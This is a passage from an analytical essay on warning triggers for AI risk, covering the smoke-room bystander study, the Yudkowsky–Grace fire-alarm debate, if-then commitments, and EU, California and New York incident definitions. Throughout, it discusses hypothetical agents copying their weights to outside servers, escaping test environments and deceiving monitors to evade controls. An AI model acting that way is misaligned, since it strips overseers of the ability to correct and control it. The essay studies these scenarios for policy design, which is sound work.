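Self-driving cars come close to having all three. California requires companies testing them to report collisions and miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses self-driving cars as the case with reliable figures against which to check a method borrowed from disease surveillance. People also know how car crashes cause injuries, and the state can act on the figures.

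For most other AI systems, the statistics are missing. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Abraham and colleagues explain that a rise in the count could mean the systems have become more dangerous, more people are using them, or journalists have become more interested. To tell these explanations apart, analysts need to know how much people use the systems. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate usage from the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked the best-known software.

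One proposal has experts place each kind of harm in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated", much as health agencies did when COVID-19 data were poor. This seems sensible for fraud or bad medical advice, but it is less useful for AI catastrophe. The phases track how common one kind of harm is, such as fraud growing from ten cases to a thousand. People who fear catastrophe claim that a contained breakout could be followed by a different kind of event, and for that they need an event tree.

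Gomez and colleagues come closer to what the older fields do. They wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tried them on ten cases. One criterion is modelled on the list of diseases that countries must always report. An incident goes straight to the highest level if an AI system has helped someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has stolen a model's weights, or if the developer has lost control of a system, even if nobody has been hurt.

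A doubter could apply much of that list. But smallpox is on WHO's list because it killed hundreds of millions of people. Gomez and colleagues set three conditions that justify acting before any harm occurs, including that severe, irreversible harm is highly probable without action. The doubter disputes that this condition holds for an escaped AI agent, and so has no reason to want such an escape on the list, even though they could recognise one.

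The near-miss criterion is better than the NRC's score in one respect. It covers a narrowly averted incident that reveals a fault affecting other systems or countries, which is why Davis-Besse mattered. In the trial, a case of "strategic misalignment" by an autonomous agent triggered an alert, the middle of three outcomes, which calls for sharing information or offering support. A near miss involving an alleged plot to use the poison ricin triggered no response. Gomez and colleagues found that such criteria fail when the data or definitions they depend on are missing.

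AI has no accepted authority either, though there is demand for one. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post on the AI Incident Database's website that said deepfake fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* called the post a "study" and reported that it had found fraud on an industrial scale.

AI's position is most mixed on mechanisms. Security engineers understand how a program gets out of a test environment, and they can measure how often monitoring software catches it. They could already draw the first few branches of an event tree and assign them rough probabilities. Later branches would require the probability that an escaped agent keeps itself running, gains resources and resists every attempt to stop it. People who accept the risk and people who doubt it give very different estimates for those branches, and they have no failure records to consult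 like those for pumps in nuclear plants.

The NRC's programme suggests a way to use the part of the tree that people can agree on. Its analysts stop at core damage and do not estimate how many people would die. Three Mile Island reached that point but did almost no measurable harm to anyone. An AI programme could likewise stop at an intermediate state that both sides want to avoid, such as an agent running on outside computers where its developer can't shut it down. Analysts could score a breakout by how close it came to that state. A doubter could accept the score, and even help calculate it, while believing that such an agent would be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe.

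## Fire alarms: acting together without agreeing about the danger

An agreed score for an AI breakout would not make anyone act on it. People can accept the same facts and still wait for someone else to act first, even when each is privately worried. An event has practical independence only if it gets them to act anyway, and the usual model for this is a fire alarm. People leave schools and offices when one rings, though most of them expect no fire.

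The comparison with AI comes from a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that there will never be a fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do roughly whatever human minds can do). He based the argument on a psychology experiment from the 1960s.

### The smoke-filled room

Latane and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, asked male students to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room. After a few minutes, white smoke began coming through a wall vent. The researchers watched for six minutes to see whether anyone would report it. By then, the smoke was thick enough to make it hard to see.

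Of 24 students who sat alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke. Ten others each sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and carried on writing. Only one of the ten reported it, while the rest coughed, rubbed their eyes and waved the fumes away from their questionnaires.

The researchers also tested eight groups of three students, with no actors. If each student had behaved like those who were alone, the chance of all three staying quiet would have been 0.25³, so about 98% of groups should have included someone who reported the smoke. Only three of the eight groups did, or 38%. With only eight groups, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76%, but that whole range is far below 98%.

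*Bystander Effect*, an entry by the open-science group FORRT, and *Bystander Apathy*, a LessWrong post, both discuss why groups often fail to act. One explanation is diffusion of responsibility, which *Bystander Effect* describes as people in groups feeling less responsible because they assume that others will step in. The other is pluralistic ignorance. A textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, explains that people look to those around them for information without realising that the others are just as unsure and are looking to them for the same reason. Pluralistic ignorance fits the smoke room better, since everyone there was breathing the smoke and leaving the problem to others would not have made anyone safe.

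It is less clear whether the students were embarrassed or mistaken. Those who stayed said afterwards that they had not thought there was a fire. They had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested that it was a truth gas to make them answer honestly. Latane and Darley thought that seeing other people stay calm had changed how the students interpreted the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks people misread their own reluctance, which feels like doubt about the fire but is a fear of looking foolish. He points out that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, so if doubt were holding people back, they should hesitate more when an alarm rings than when they see smoke. This assumes people know that an alarm is weaker evidence, and many probably don't.

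Researchers have tested the bystander effect many times since 1968, mostly with emergencies other than fire. A 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida covered 56 comparisons between people alone and people in company, most of which showed the effect. The review *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* cites similar results from cinema experiments, in which people who stayed in their seats kept others from leaving. It also cites a study in which experts relied less on what others did than untrained people did.

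Skeptoid, a podcast that examines popular beliefs, contrasts the smoke room with a study of real public conflicts caught on security cameras, in which somebody intervened about 90% of the time. But a fight is easy to recognize. Groups seem to freeze most when they can't tell what is happening, and people watching AI are in the same position.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky's argument has five steps:

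1. People who see ambiguous signs of danger hold back for fear of looking foolish, and each takes the others' calm as reassurance.
2. A fire alarm frees them to act, mainly by making it common knowledge that they can leave without embarrassment. Its value as evidence matters much less. Yudkowsky can't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire.
3. People who say it is too early to work on AI safety are in effect waiting for a signal like this about AGI.
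4. Every sign that AGI is near will be arguable until AGI exists.
5. So no alarm will come, and anyone who waits for one will wait too long.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Two people may both notice smoke without either knowing that the other has seen it. When a bell rings, they both hear it, and the fact that it rang becomes common knowledge between them.

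Yudkowsky thinks the signs will always be open to dispute, for several reasons. Even inventors often fail to foresee their own success, and people outside the leading project know even less. In 1901, two years before he and his brother flew, Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one.

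Achievements in AI also tend to look less impressive once they happen. If a machine does something that seemed to need general intelligence, observers can conclude either that machines are getting closer to general intelligence or that the task never needed it. Yudkowsky thinks the main lesson of IBM's Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 was that chess is easier than people had assumed. He drew a different lesson from AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, because its methods looked more general. But he admits that anyone could say Go was easy too.

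At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, and one suggestion was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to. Language models reached about 90% in 2019, and researchers then asked whether the models had exploited accidental patterns in the questions. That may well have been the right question, but Yudkowsky would also have predicted that they would ask it.

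He says that leading researchers have already published what would convince them that AGI is close. They would have to see how to build it with their current tools, stop finding their work difficult, or be impressed by how clever a system seemed in conversation. He thinks these signs would come very late, if they came before AGI at all. He seems to have been wrong about conversation, because chatbots have impressed millions of people since 2022 without settling whether AGI is near. But this supports his larger claim that people would keep arguing about the signs.

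His argument is about whether AGI is close, but people who agree that it is close can still disagree about whether it is dangerous. An alarm that got people to act on the danger would have to overcome both disagreements.

### How weak evidence can empty a building

This example uses invented numbers to show how a fire bell could have more effect than smoke. Suppose someone would lose 1,000 points by being caught in a fire, 1 by walking outside, and another 20 from embarrassment if nobody else walked out. If they put the chance of fire at 1%, they expect to lose 10 points by staying, 21 by leaving alone and 1 by leaving with everyone else. If nobody else leaves, staying is better unless they put the chance of fire above 2.1%.

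Now suppose a bell rings that everyone treats as the signal to leave. Leaving is no longer embarrassing, so anyone who puts the chance of fire above 0.1% is better off outside. People who think the chance is 0.2% and people who think it is 2% can leave together without changing their estimates.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Kyle Thomas and colleagues (2014) had volunteers play merchants who could earn more by working together but would lose out if only one of them tried. The volunteers were more willing to try when a loudspeaker had announced the opportunity to both than when they were less sure what the other knew.

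The example is less encouraging for AI, because restricting AI requires a greater sacrifice than evacuating a building. If going outside meant losing 50 points instead of 1, people would leave together only if they put the chance of fire above 5%, and alone only if they put it above 7%. Removing the embarrassment would then affect only those whose estimates fell between 5% and 7%. An alarm helps most when people are held back mainly by fear of standing out, but someone who thinks AI catastrophe is a fantasy has other reasons not to act.

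### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), the founder of AI Impacts, answered Yudkowsky in an essay arguing that fire alarms rarely work the way he describes, even for fires, so it matters less that AI lacks one. She doesn't predict that AGI will have a fire alarm.

Grace begins with people who ignore fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke-room experiment, an alarm rings as smoke comes in. A woman on her own gets up to investigate, while people sitting with actors stay where they are. In another filmed experiment, people who hear an alarm wait for someone to tell them what to do, then move quickly when a person in a vest tells them to leave. Grace also collected a month of tweets about people ignoring alarms in an airport, a hospital and several homes. She also discusses the 1979 Woolworths fire, which killed ten people, all in the store's restaurant. Some customers there reportedly wanted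 to finish their meals or pay before leaving, though she isn't sure how well this explains the deaths.

Tweets and television experiments are weak evidence, and actors who ignore an alarm on purpose differ from a group of confused strangers. Still, these examples create a problem for Yudkowsky's explanation. If people know that others sometimes ignore alarms, nobody can be sure that everyone considers it acceptable to leave. Grace also asks what an alarm makes common knowledge. It can't be the presence of a fire, since there usually isn't one. It might be a small chance of fire, but hardly anyone knows what that chance is.

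She suggests several other ways an alarm might get people out. The last column of the table shows what each requires of someone who doubts there is a fire.

| How the alarm works | Why people leave | What a doubter has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal evidence | A worried person can point to the alarm instead of their own sense of smell | That it is reasonable to check |
| An excuse | There is a reason to go that has nothing to do with fear, such as a frail mother who wants to go outside | Nothing about fire |
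| Authority | Anyone who stays will have trouble with the university police or the fire brigade | That someone will enforce the rule |
| Norms | Cooperative people leave when an alarm rings | That other people expect it |
| Prior commitment | They said earlier that they would go if the alarm rang | Their own promise |
| Discomfort | The noise is unbearable | Nothing about fire |
| Waking sleepers | They had not noticed any sign of fire before | That the alarm is some evidence of fire |

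Grace guesses that fire alarms help mostly by alerting people who are asleep or elsewhere in the building, and that authority also explains much of the response in schools and dormitories. She thinks impersonal evidence matters more than common knowledge. She says plenty of impersonal evidence already exists for AI, such as a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and mentioning that survey is easier than saying that AI seems scary.

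Several of these mechanisms could get even a person who is certain there is no fire to leave. In the example with points, if the siren is so unpleasant that people lose 3 points by staying and only 1 by leaving, leaving is better even when the chance of fire is zero. A fine for staying would have the same effect. A siren or fine gives an event much stronger practical independence than common knowledge can, but somebody has to have the power to install the siren or impose the fine.

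### Concern that grows by degrees

Grace thinks that when there is no alarm, people usually respond to danger through conversation. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell something. Another person sniffs and wonders if it is smoke, a third gets up to look, and the group becomes more worried or less worried with each exchange. Embarrassment slows this down, because people make the first remark as a joke so they can back out of it, but it rarely stops everyone. Once one person has risked looking foolish, the next person finds it easier. She thinks large groups have come to worry about the ozone layer, climate change and other dangers in this way, without a single moment that settled the matter.

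If the worried group grows large enough, its members start to support each other and look down on the people who stayed inside. Being worried may then reflect which side someone is on more than how frightened they are. This can make it easier for new people to join, but Grace suspects it also makes it harder for everyone to reach agreement.

Grace isn't sure that fear of looking frightened is what holds people back. A group that reacts less than a lone individual may sometimes be right, because it has more information. Or people may hesitate because walking out looks like an attempt to lead, and they would lose status if nobody followed. Saying "I'm just going outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person" should make leaving harder if people are ashamed of being afraid, but easier if they are worried about seeming to give orders. Her intuition is that it would make leaving easier.

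Grace's most useful point for AI is that people build fire alarms, and respond to them because earlier generations installed smoke detectors, wrote rules about them and ran drills. Yudkowsky, by contrast, writes as though an AI fire alarm would be a development in AI that left no room for argument. A respected person publicly changing their mind can have some of the same effect as an alarm. Grace says that Stephen Hawking calling AI a problem was arguably more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because he took responsibility for the judgement.

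### What would decide between them

Yudkowsky and Grace agree that social pressure makes people less cautious than they should be. They disagree about whether people need a single public signal to overcome that pressure, and about whether the evidence on AI will stay equally unclear until the end.

Researchers could test the claim about the signal by keeping the evidence the same and changing only how public the warning is. They could let a little smoke into a room and either warn everyone with a siren or send the same warning silently to each person's phone, without saying who else received it. The siren should clear the room much faster if alarms work through common knowledge, but only slightly faster if people mainly want a reason they can give for leaving.

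An evacuation study favours Grace's view on authority. In the early 1990s, Guylène Proulx and Jonathan Sime ran drills in an underground station in Newcastle. When they used only the alarm bell, the station was still not clear after almost 15 minutes. When staff gave precise instructions over the loudspeakers, passengers were out in about six. Yudkowsky could reasonably reply that the bell had not created common knowledge, because nobody had taught the passengers what it meant. But he would then be conceding that an alarm depends on preparation as well as loudness.

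Yudkowsky's and Grace's accounts differ on how concern about AI should change over time. Yudkowsky's predicts that people will explain away each new sign and that their uncertainty will feel much the same from year to year. Grace's predicts that concern will rise unevenly as evidence builds up and more people speak out. Events since 2017 partly support both. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and several heads of AI companies signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no new evidence, but it made the worry much more respectable, as Hawking's remarks had, without producing agreement on what to do.

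Grace probably has the better account of how people become concerned. But she shows only that groups often manage without an alarm, and an AI catastrophe might not leave them enough time. She admits that the usual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge". If she is right that alarms have to be built, the lack of one for AI is still a problem, though people could do something about it.

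### Who has to believe in fires

One common type of smoke detector sounds an alarm when smoke scatters enough light onto a sensor. A tenant who is certain the cause is burnt toast can still agree that the alarm has sounded. The trigger has definitional independence because it is defined by smoke rather than danger, and epistemic independence because the tenant can hear the alarm.

But a committee had to choose the level of smoke that sets off an alarm. UL 217, the American standard for household smoke alarms, has used tests with burning furniture foam and hamburgers. An alarm must sound before smoke from smouldering foam blocks 12% of the light over one foot, or 5% if the foam is in flames. It must not sound before smoke from cooking hamburgers blocks 1.5%. The committee chose these limits because it knew that foam fires kill people and that cooking hamburgers is usually safe.

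The people who wrote the evacuation rules also knew that schools could burn down. American cities tightened their school fire rules after a fire at Our Lady of the Angels School in Chicago killed 92 children and three nuns in December 1958.

A detector therefore still depends on a judgement about risk, but other people made most of that judgement earlier. The tenant doesn't have to believe that this building is on fire, but the people who made the rules had to believe that buildings catch fire. A tenant who thinks burnt toast set off the alarm usually believes that too. Someone who doubts AI risk doubts that this kind of danger exists, so they can confirm that an AI alarm has sounded and still question why it was built.

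Grace suggests that officials can write cautious rules because they write them away from any emergency, when caution doesn't make them look frightened. This should reduce embarrassment, but it won't convince someone who doubts the danger.

Even so, people can agree to build an alarm without accepting the conclusion about risk. Someone who puts the chance of a fire at one in a thousand can vote for a smoke detector, and a landlord who thinks it is zero may install one to avoid a fine. A doubter may also expect to lose little by making a promise about an event they think is unlikely. Suppose the alarm is an AI agent copying itself out of a laboratory, and the agreed response is a pause that the doubter counts as a loss of 100 points. If they think there is a 2% chance of such an escape, they expect to lose 2 points by agreeing, so refusing would be odd for someone who claims to be confident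 that it won't happen.

The bargain is much worse for a doubter who thinks that agents will often escape and do no harm. If they think a harmless escape has a 40% chance of setting off the alarm, they expect to lose 40 points for nothing. They would want a higher threshold or a response that loses them fewer points, and both sides would then argue about which escapes are harmless, like smoke from cooking hamburgers. This is easier to argue about than extinction because engineers can study escapes. But they can't test the threshold against a real AI catastrophe, as the committee tested smoke alarms against burning foam.

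### When the alarm is false

Lowering an alarm's threshold catches more fires and sets off more false alarms. Grace remembers fleeing an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that by the last time she was fairly unconcerned about fire. Better evidence comes from a randomised trial by Beth Mueller and colleagues (2008), who gave households one of two types of smoke alarm, one of which is more easily set off by cooking. Nine months later, about 20% of the more easily triggered alarms no longer worked, compared with about 5% of the other type. Often, someone had removed or disconnected the battery.

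The evidence from weather warnings is mixed. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. A false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. But JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether residents said they would take shelter. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) found that unnecessary hurricane evacuations had little effect on whether people planned to leave the next time. Deaths are a more objective measure than survey answers, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect the number of deaths.

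People seem to tolerate false alarms better when they know how uncertain a warning is. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) asked volunteers to decide whether to salt a town's roads on winter nights. The volunteers were less likely to follow the advice they were given when it had produced many false alarms, but adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved their compliance and their decisions. An AI alarm could likewise come with a published estimate of how often it is expected to sound when nothing is seriously wrong.

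False alarms would be harder to identify for AI than for fires. Firefighters can usually tell residents within minutes whether there was a fire. If engineers shut down an escaped agent, nobody can check what it would have done next, so worried people will record a near miss and doubters a false alarm. Each such episode would make the doubters less willing to respond, and the alarm exists largely to get them to act. They would probably tolerate more of these episodes if the agreed response were an inspection instead of a long shutdown, just as most people will check the toaster when a smoke alarm goes off, even if they have done it many times before.

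## Triggers for AI written in advance

To set up an alarm for AI, people would have to agree now on which event will trigger it and how they will respond. AI companies have published such rules for themselves since 2023, and the European Union, California and New York have written definitions of a reportable AI incident into law. Each rule has a fixed wording, so anyone can check whether a person who doubts the danger could apply it.

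### If-then commitments

In Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky explains a kind of promise he had helped develop the year before. Under such a promise, if an AI model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place and will delay releasing or developing the model until it does. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers recommended these promises in *Science* in 2024, according to *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*.

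Karnofsky's main example is an AI model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The commitment takes four steps:

1. Choose a tripwire, meaning the capability that triggers the response. Here the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps over 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.
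2. Fix the response. The developer may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get this advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer who can't do both should not even keep the model.
3. Design the tests. Ideally, some novices would try to make a weapon with the model's help and others with only a search engine. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers use substitutes, from laboratory work on a harmless organism to a quiz about biology.
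4. Leave a buffer by acting when the tests suggest the capability is close, before it has clearly arrived.

Passing a quiz is much easier than making a weapon, so a model that fails is probably safe in this respect, but one that passes may be safe too.

Karnofsky says that people can adopt such a commitment without agreeing on whether the danger is imminent. Those who expect the capability soon will expect the protections soon, and those who think it will never arrive will expect to pay only for some tests. This is practical independence, and it works like the doubter's promise about an escape they consider unlikely, which is easy to make. But both sides have to agree that the capability *would* be dangerous if it arrived. Nearly everyone accepts this about advice on making nerve gas, but some don't accept it about an AI agent that can run its own research.

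*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives criteria for choosing a tripwire that openly depend on a theory of the risk. The tripwire must have a plausible threat model, meaning an account of how the capability would lead to harm. Unless difficult protections are in place, there should also be a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe that does more than $10 billion of damage, or at least a nontrivial likelihood of one that does more than $100 billion.

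He proposes six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern hacking, one concerns cheap mass persuasion, and one concerns the automation of AI research itself. None refers to a model's goals. Someone who doesn't believe in the risk of misalignment could therefore accept the first five because they fear terrorists, hackers and propagandists. They would have less reason to accept the sixth, since automated research is dangerous mainly if AI could improve faster than people can control it.

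All six are capabilities, whereas a warning shot is an event. The news site Transformer pointed to a similar idea in an academic proposal that covers both capabilities and events. The proposal would prepare policy responses in advance for conditions that might arise, including specific demonstrated harms.

### The legal definitions

Legislators have mostly defined events, and they usually require a report in response. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main definitions and find that some cover only harm that has happened, while others also cover harm that could have happened. The second group should be divided further, because a clause can refer either to something a system did or to how dangerous someone judges the system to be.

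The European definition is in Article 3(49) of the AI Act. California's is in SB 53, a 2025 law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had its own definition until New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced it with California's four clauses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its terms in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). Those terms have no legal force, but the European Commission (2025) tries to follow them in its guidance.

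| Definition | Clause | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| EU, "serious incident" | Death, or serious harm to someone's health | Harm |
| | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Harm |
| | Infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights | Harm, as a court would judge it |
| | Serious harm to property or the environment | Harm |
| California and New York, "critical safety incident" | Someone gets at, changes or takes a model's weights without authorisation, causing death or injury | Behaviour and harm |
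| | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | Harm |
| | Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | Behaviour and harm |
| | A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Behaviour and a judgement of risk |
| OECD, "AI incident" | Injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Harm |
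| OECD, "AI hazard" | An event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident | A judgement of risk |

Only California's full reporting duty is in force. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

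Providers of high-risk AI systems in Europe were due to start reporting serious incidents in August 2026 under *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), with deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law moved the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

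The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists detecting risks early as one aim of incident reports. A definition based entirely on harms is an odd way to do that, because the reports can reveal a risk before more people are hurt but only after someone has been.

### A breakout that hurts nobody

Suppose an AI agent copies its own weights to an outside server and engineers shut it down before it does any damage. Many people worried about AI risk would call this a warning shot.

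It isn't a serious incident under the EU's definition, because it led to none of the four harms. It might still be reportable if the agent runs on a general-purpose model that the EU classes as a systemic risk, because developers of these models have a separate duty to report. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of model weights. The Commission says reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is similar to the rule against blame in air accident investigation.

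The first clause of California's law covers stolen or copied weights, but only if someone is injured or killed. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, legislators added that condition late, both to this clause and to the one on loss of control. Without the condition, the breakout would probably have been reportable.

Gomez and colleagues identify the clause on deception as the only part of California's definition that doesn't require confirmed harm. The clause has three conditions. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, which rules out many of the experiments that Carlsmith expects to produce early warnings. And the way the model deceived its developer must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". An agent that found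 an open network connection and left without deceiving anyone would not meet the first condition.

The law sets its threshold for catastrophe far below extinction. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. People can therefore apply the clause without believing that AI is likely to cause human extinction. A sceptic who puts the chance of that at 0.1% may still think a billion-dollar cyberattack quite likely.

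Developers do have to believe that the deception showed that the danger had increased. If a developer thinks a harmless model would deceive its monitors just as often as a dangerous one, the deception is not evidence of increased danger, and the developer has nothing to report. Gwern's complaint applies to this clause more than to any other in the table, because the event counts only for someone who already thinks it points towards catastrophe. Nuclear analysts make a comparable judgement when they score a reactor fault, but they have a model of the plant to calculate with.

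In New York, a developer can't avoid reporting an incident simply by never concluding that one has occurred. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report after they decide that an incident has occurred or learn facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. In California, by contrast, companies have to report only once an incident has definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). But in New York the belief must still be that the event meets the definition of an incident, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that the final law keeps the phrase about increased risk.

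The version of the RAISE Act that legislators first passed gave more examples of behaviour. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists a model acting without a user's request and unauthorised access to its weights, neither of which had to injure anyone. But Willkie (2025) quotes a further requirement for "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so this version also combined observable behaviour with a judgement that doubters would dispute.

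### Earlier warnings and shared ones

These definitions suggest a trade-off between how early a trigger can be met and how little it depends on a prior view of the risk. People who doubt the risk can apply a clause about harm, but it is met only after the harm has occurred. A clause about behaviour can be met earlier, but somebody chose that behaviour because of a theory about where the danger lies. A clause about risk can be met earliest of all, but applying it requires assuming what the event was meant to show.

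This view has some merit, though harm isn't always easy to agree on. Under the EU's definition, the AI system must have "directly or indirectly" led to the harm, and people can argue for years about what caused a death or a blackout. DLA Piper (2025) criticises several of the EU's terms as vague or undefined. Gomez and colleagues point out that before a developer could apply the clause on fundamental rights, someone would have to list all the relevant laws, decide what infringes each one, and work out what an infringement would look like in the developer's data. People might find that impossible whether or not they believe in the risk.

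Harm clauses are not always triggered too late. An accident that kills 60 people would come early compared with human extinction, though AI systems that wait before doing harm might never cause such an accident.

Some behaviour clauses can trigger early and still be acceptable to people who doubt the risk, such as a clause that applies when a model's weights are taken. The company wants to know because the weights are worth a great deal of money, officials because a foreign government may have them, and people who fear misalignment because the model may have taken them itself. They can all support the clause without accepting each other's reasons. California had such a clause before legislators added the requirement for an injury. Gomez and colleagues explain that the injury is the part the developer is least likely to see, because a thief would use the model somewhere else.

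The trade-off is sharpest for behaviour that worries only people who hold a disputed theory, such as a model deceiving its monitors. California could make its clause on such deception easier for doubters to apply by dropping the words about increased risk. Officials would then get many reports of trivial deceptions, which those words are presumably meant to prevent. But officials could discard most of the reports, as American nuclear regulators do. That would move the disputed judgement from the developer, which has an interest in the answer, to a public office. A doubter would have little reason to refuse, since a report is a very small burden on a company compared with a pause.

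Even a perfectly worded clause wouldn't work as a fire alarm in California or New York, because the incident report would not make the danger common knowledge. Both laws exempt these reports from public records requests. California will release an anonymised summary each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Officials might hear about a serious incident within days while the public, rival companies and most researchers heard nothing.

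### Thresholds in company frameworks

Companies have attached more demanding responses to their triggers. Karnofsky quotes the triggers that three of them had published by late 2024 in his sketch of possible tripwires. Google DeepMind's threshold for biological weapons was a model that could help a non-expert in a "significantly enabling" way. OpenAI's included "meaningfully improved assistance" to anyone with basic training. Anthropic's referred to access that would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" compared with search engines and textbooks.

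The first two triggers are based on capability, unlike any of the legal definitions. A capability threshold can give the earliest warning, because researchers can test what a model can do before it has done anything wrong. Skeptics can also read the test results. Anthropic's wording calls for a judgement of risk, but its comparison with a search engine gives people something to measure.

But "significantly", "meaningfully" and "substantially" can be read in many ways. Karnofsky thinks this vagueness did little harm while models were weak, since a model that fails easy tests is far from the threshold on almost any reading. Once a model passes those tests, people have to decide what the words mean, and by then the company may have a finished product that it wants to sell.

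Karnofsky's answer is a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. For the weapons tripwire, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Passing wouldn't prove that the model was dangerous, because the world differs from a controlled test. But no harder test would be left to run, so he thinks the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model had crossed the line. A limit eval makes it much easier for people who disagree about AI to agree on whether a threshold has been reached, but the choice of threshold still depends on a threat model.

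### When models reached the thresholds

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, ranked dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. The company could continue developing a model only if the model scored "high" or lower once safeguards were in place. The Carnegie Endowment describes reaching the critical level as a trigger for pausing development. OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025 to require sufficient safeguards for models at the critical level during development as well as before release.

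In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level for cyber capability, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. The company paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra as its first model at the critical level. The release began two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

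The "if" half of the commitment worked fairly well. OpenAI gave Astra the label despite having an obvious interest in deciding that the model fell just short. The "then" half was much milder than OpenAI had promised in the 2023 version. OpenAI can fairly reply that an if-then commitment is meant to get protections in place, not to stop a model forever, and that the company delayed some work and restricted the dangerous features. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran the release and decided the protections were good enough.

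Anthropic changed its promise before any such test. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not keep its safety measures up to the required level, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

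In 2024, Karnofsky discussed similar "escape clauses", which would release a company from its commitments if a rival that did not follow them was close to building a more capable model. He hoped that this situation was not imminent. Without such a clause, a careful company might stop and lose its position to a careless one. But the clause makes a pause depend on who is ahead as well as on how dangerous the model is, and several companies in a close race could each use it because of the others.

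Anthropic's leaders say publicly that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so doubt about the danger probably did not end the pledge. People can agree on the risk, the threshold and the evidence and still break a commitment because they would lose too much by acting alone. A better definition of the trigger would not have made it easier for Anthropic to act alone.

### Stress tests for escalation

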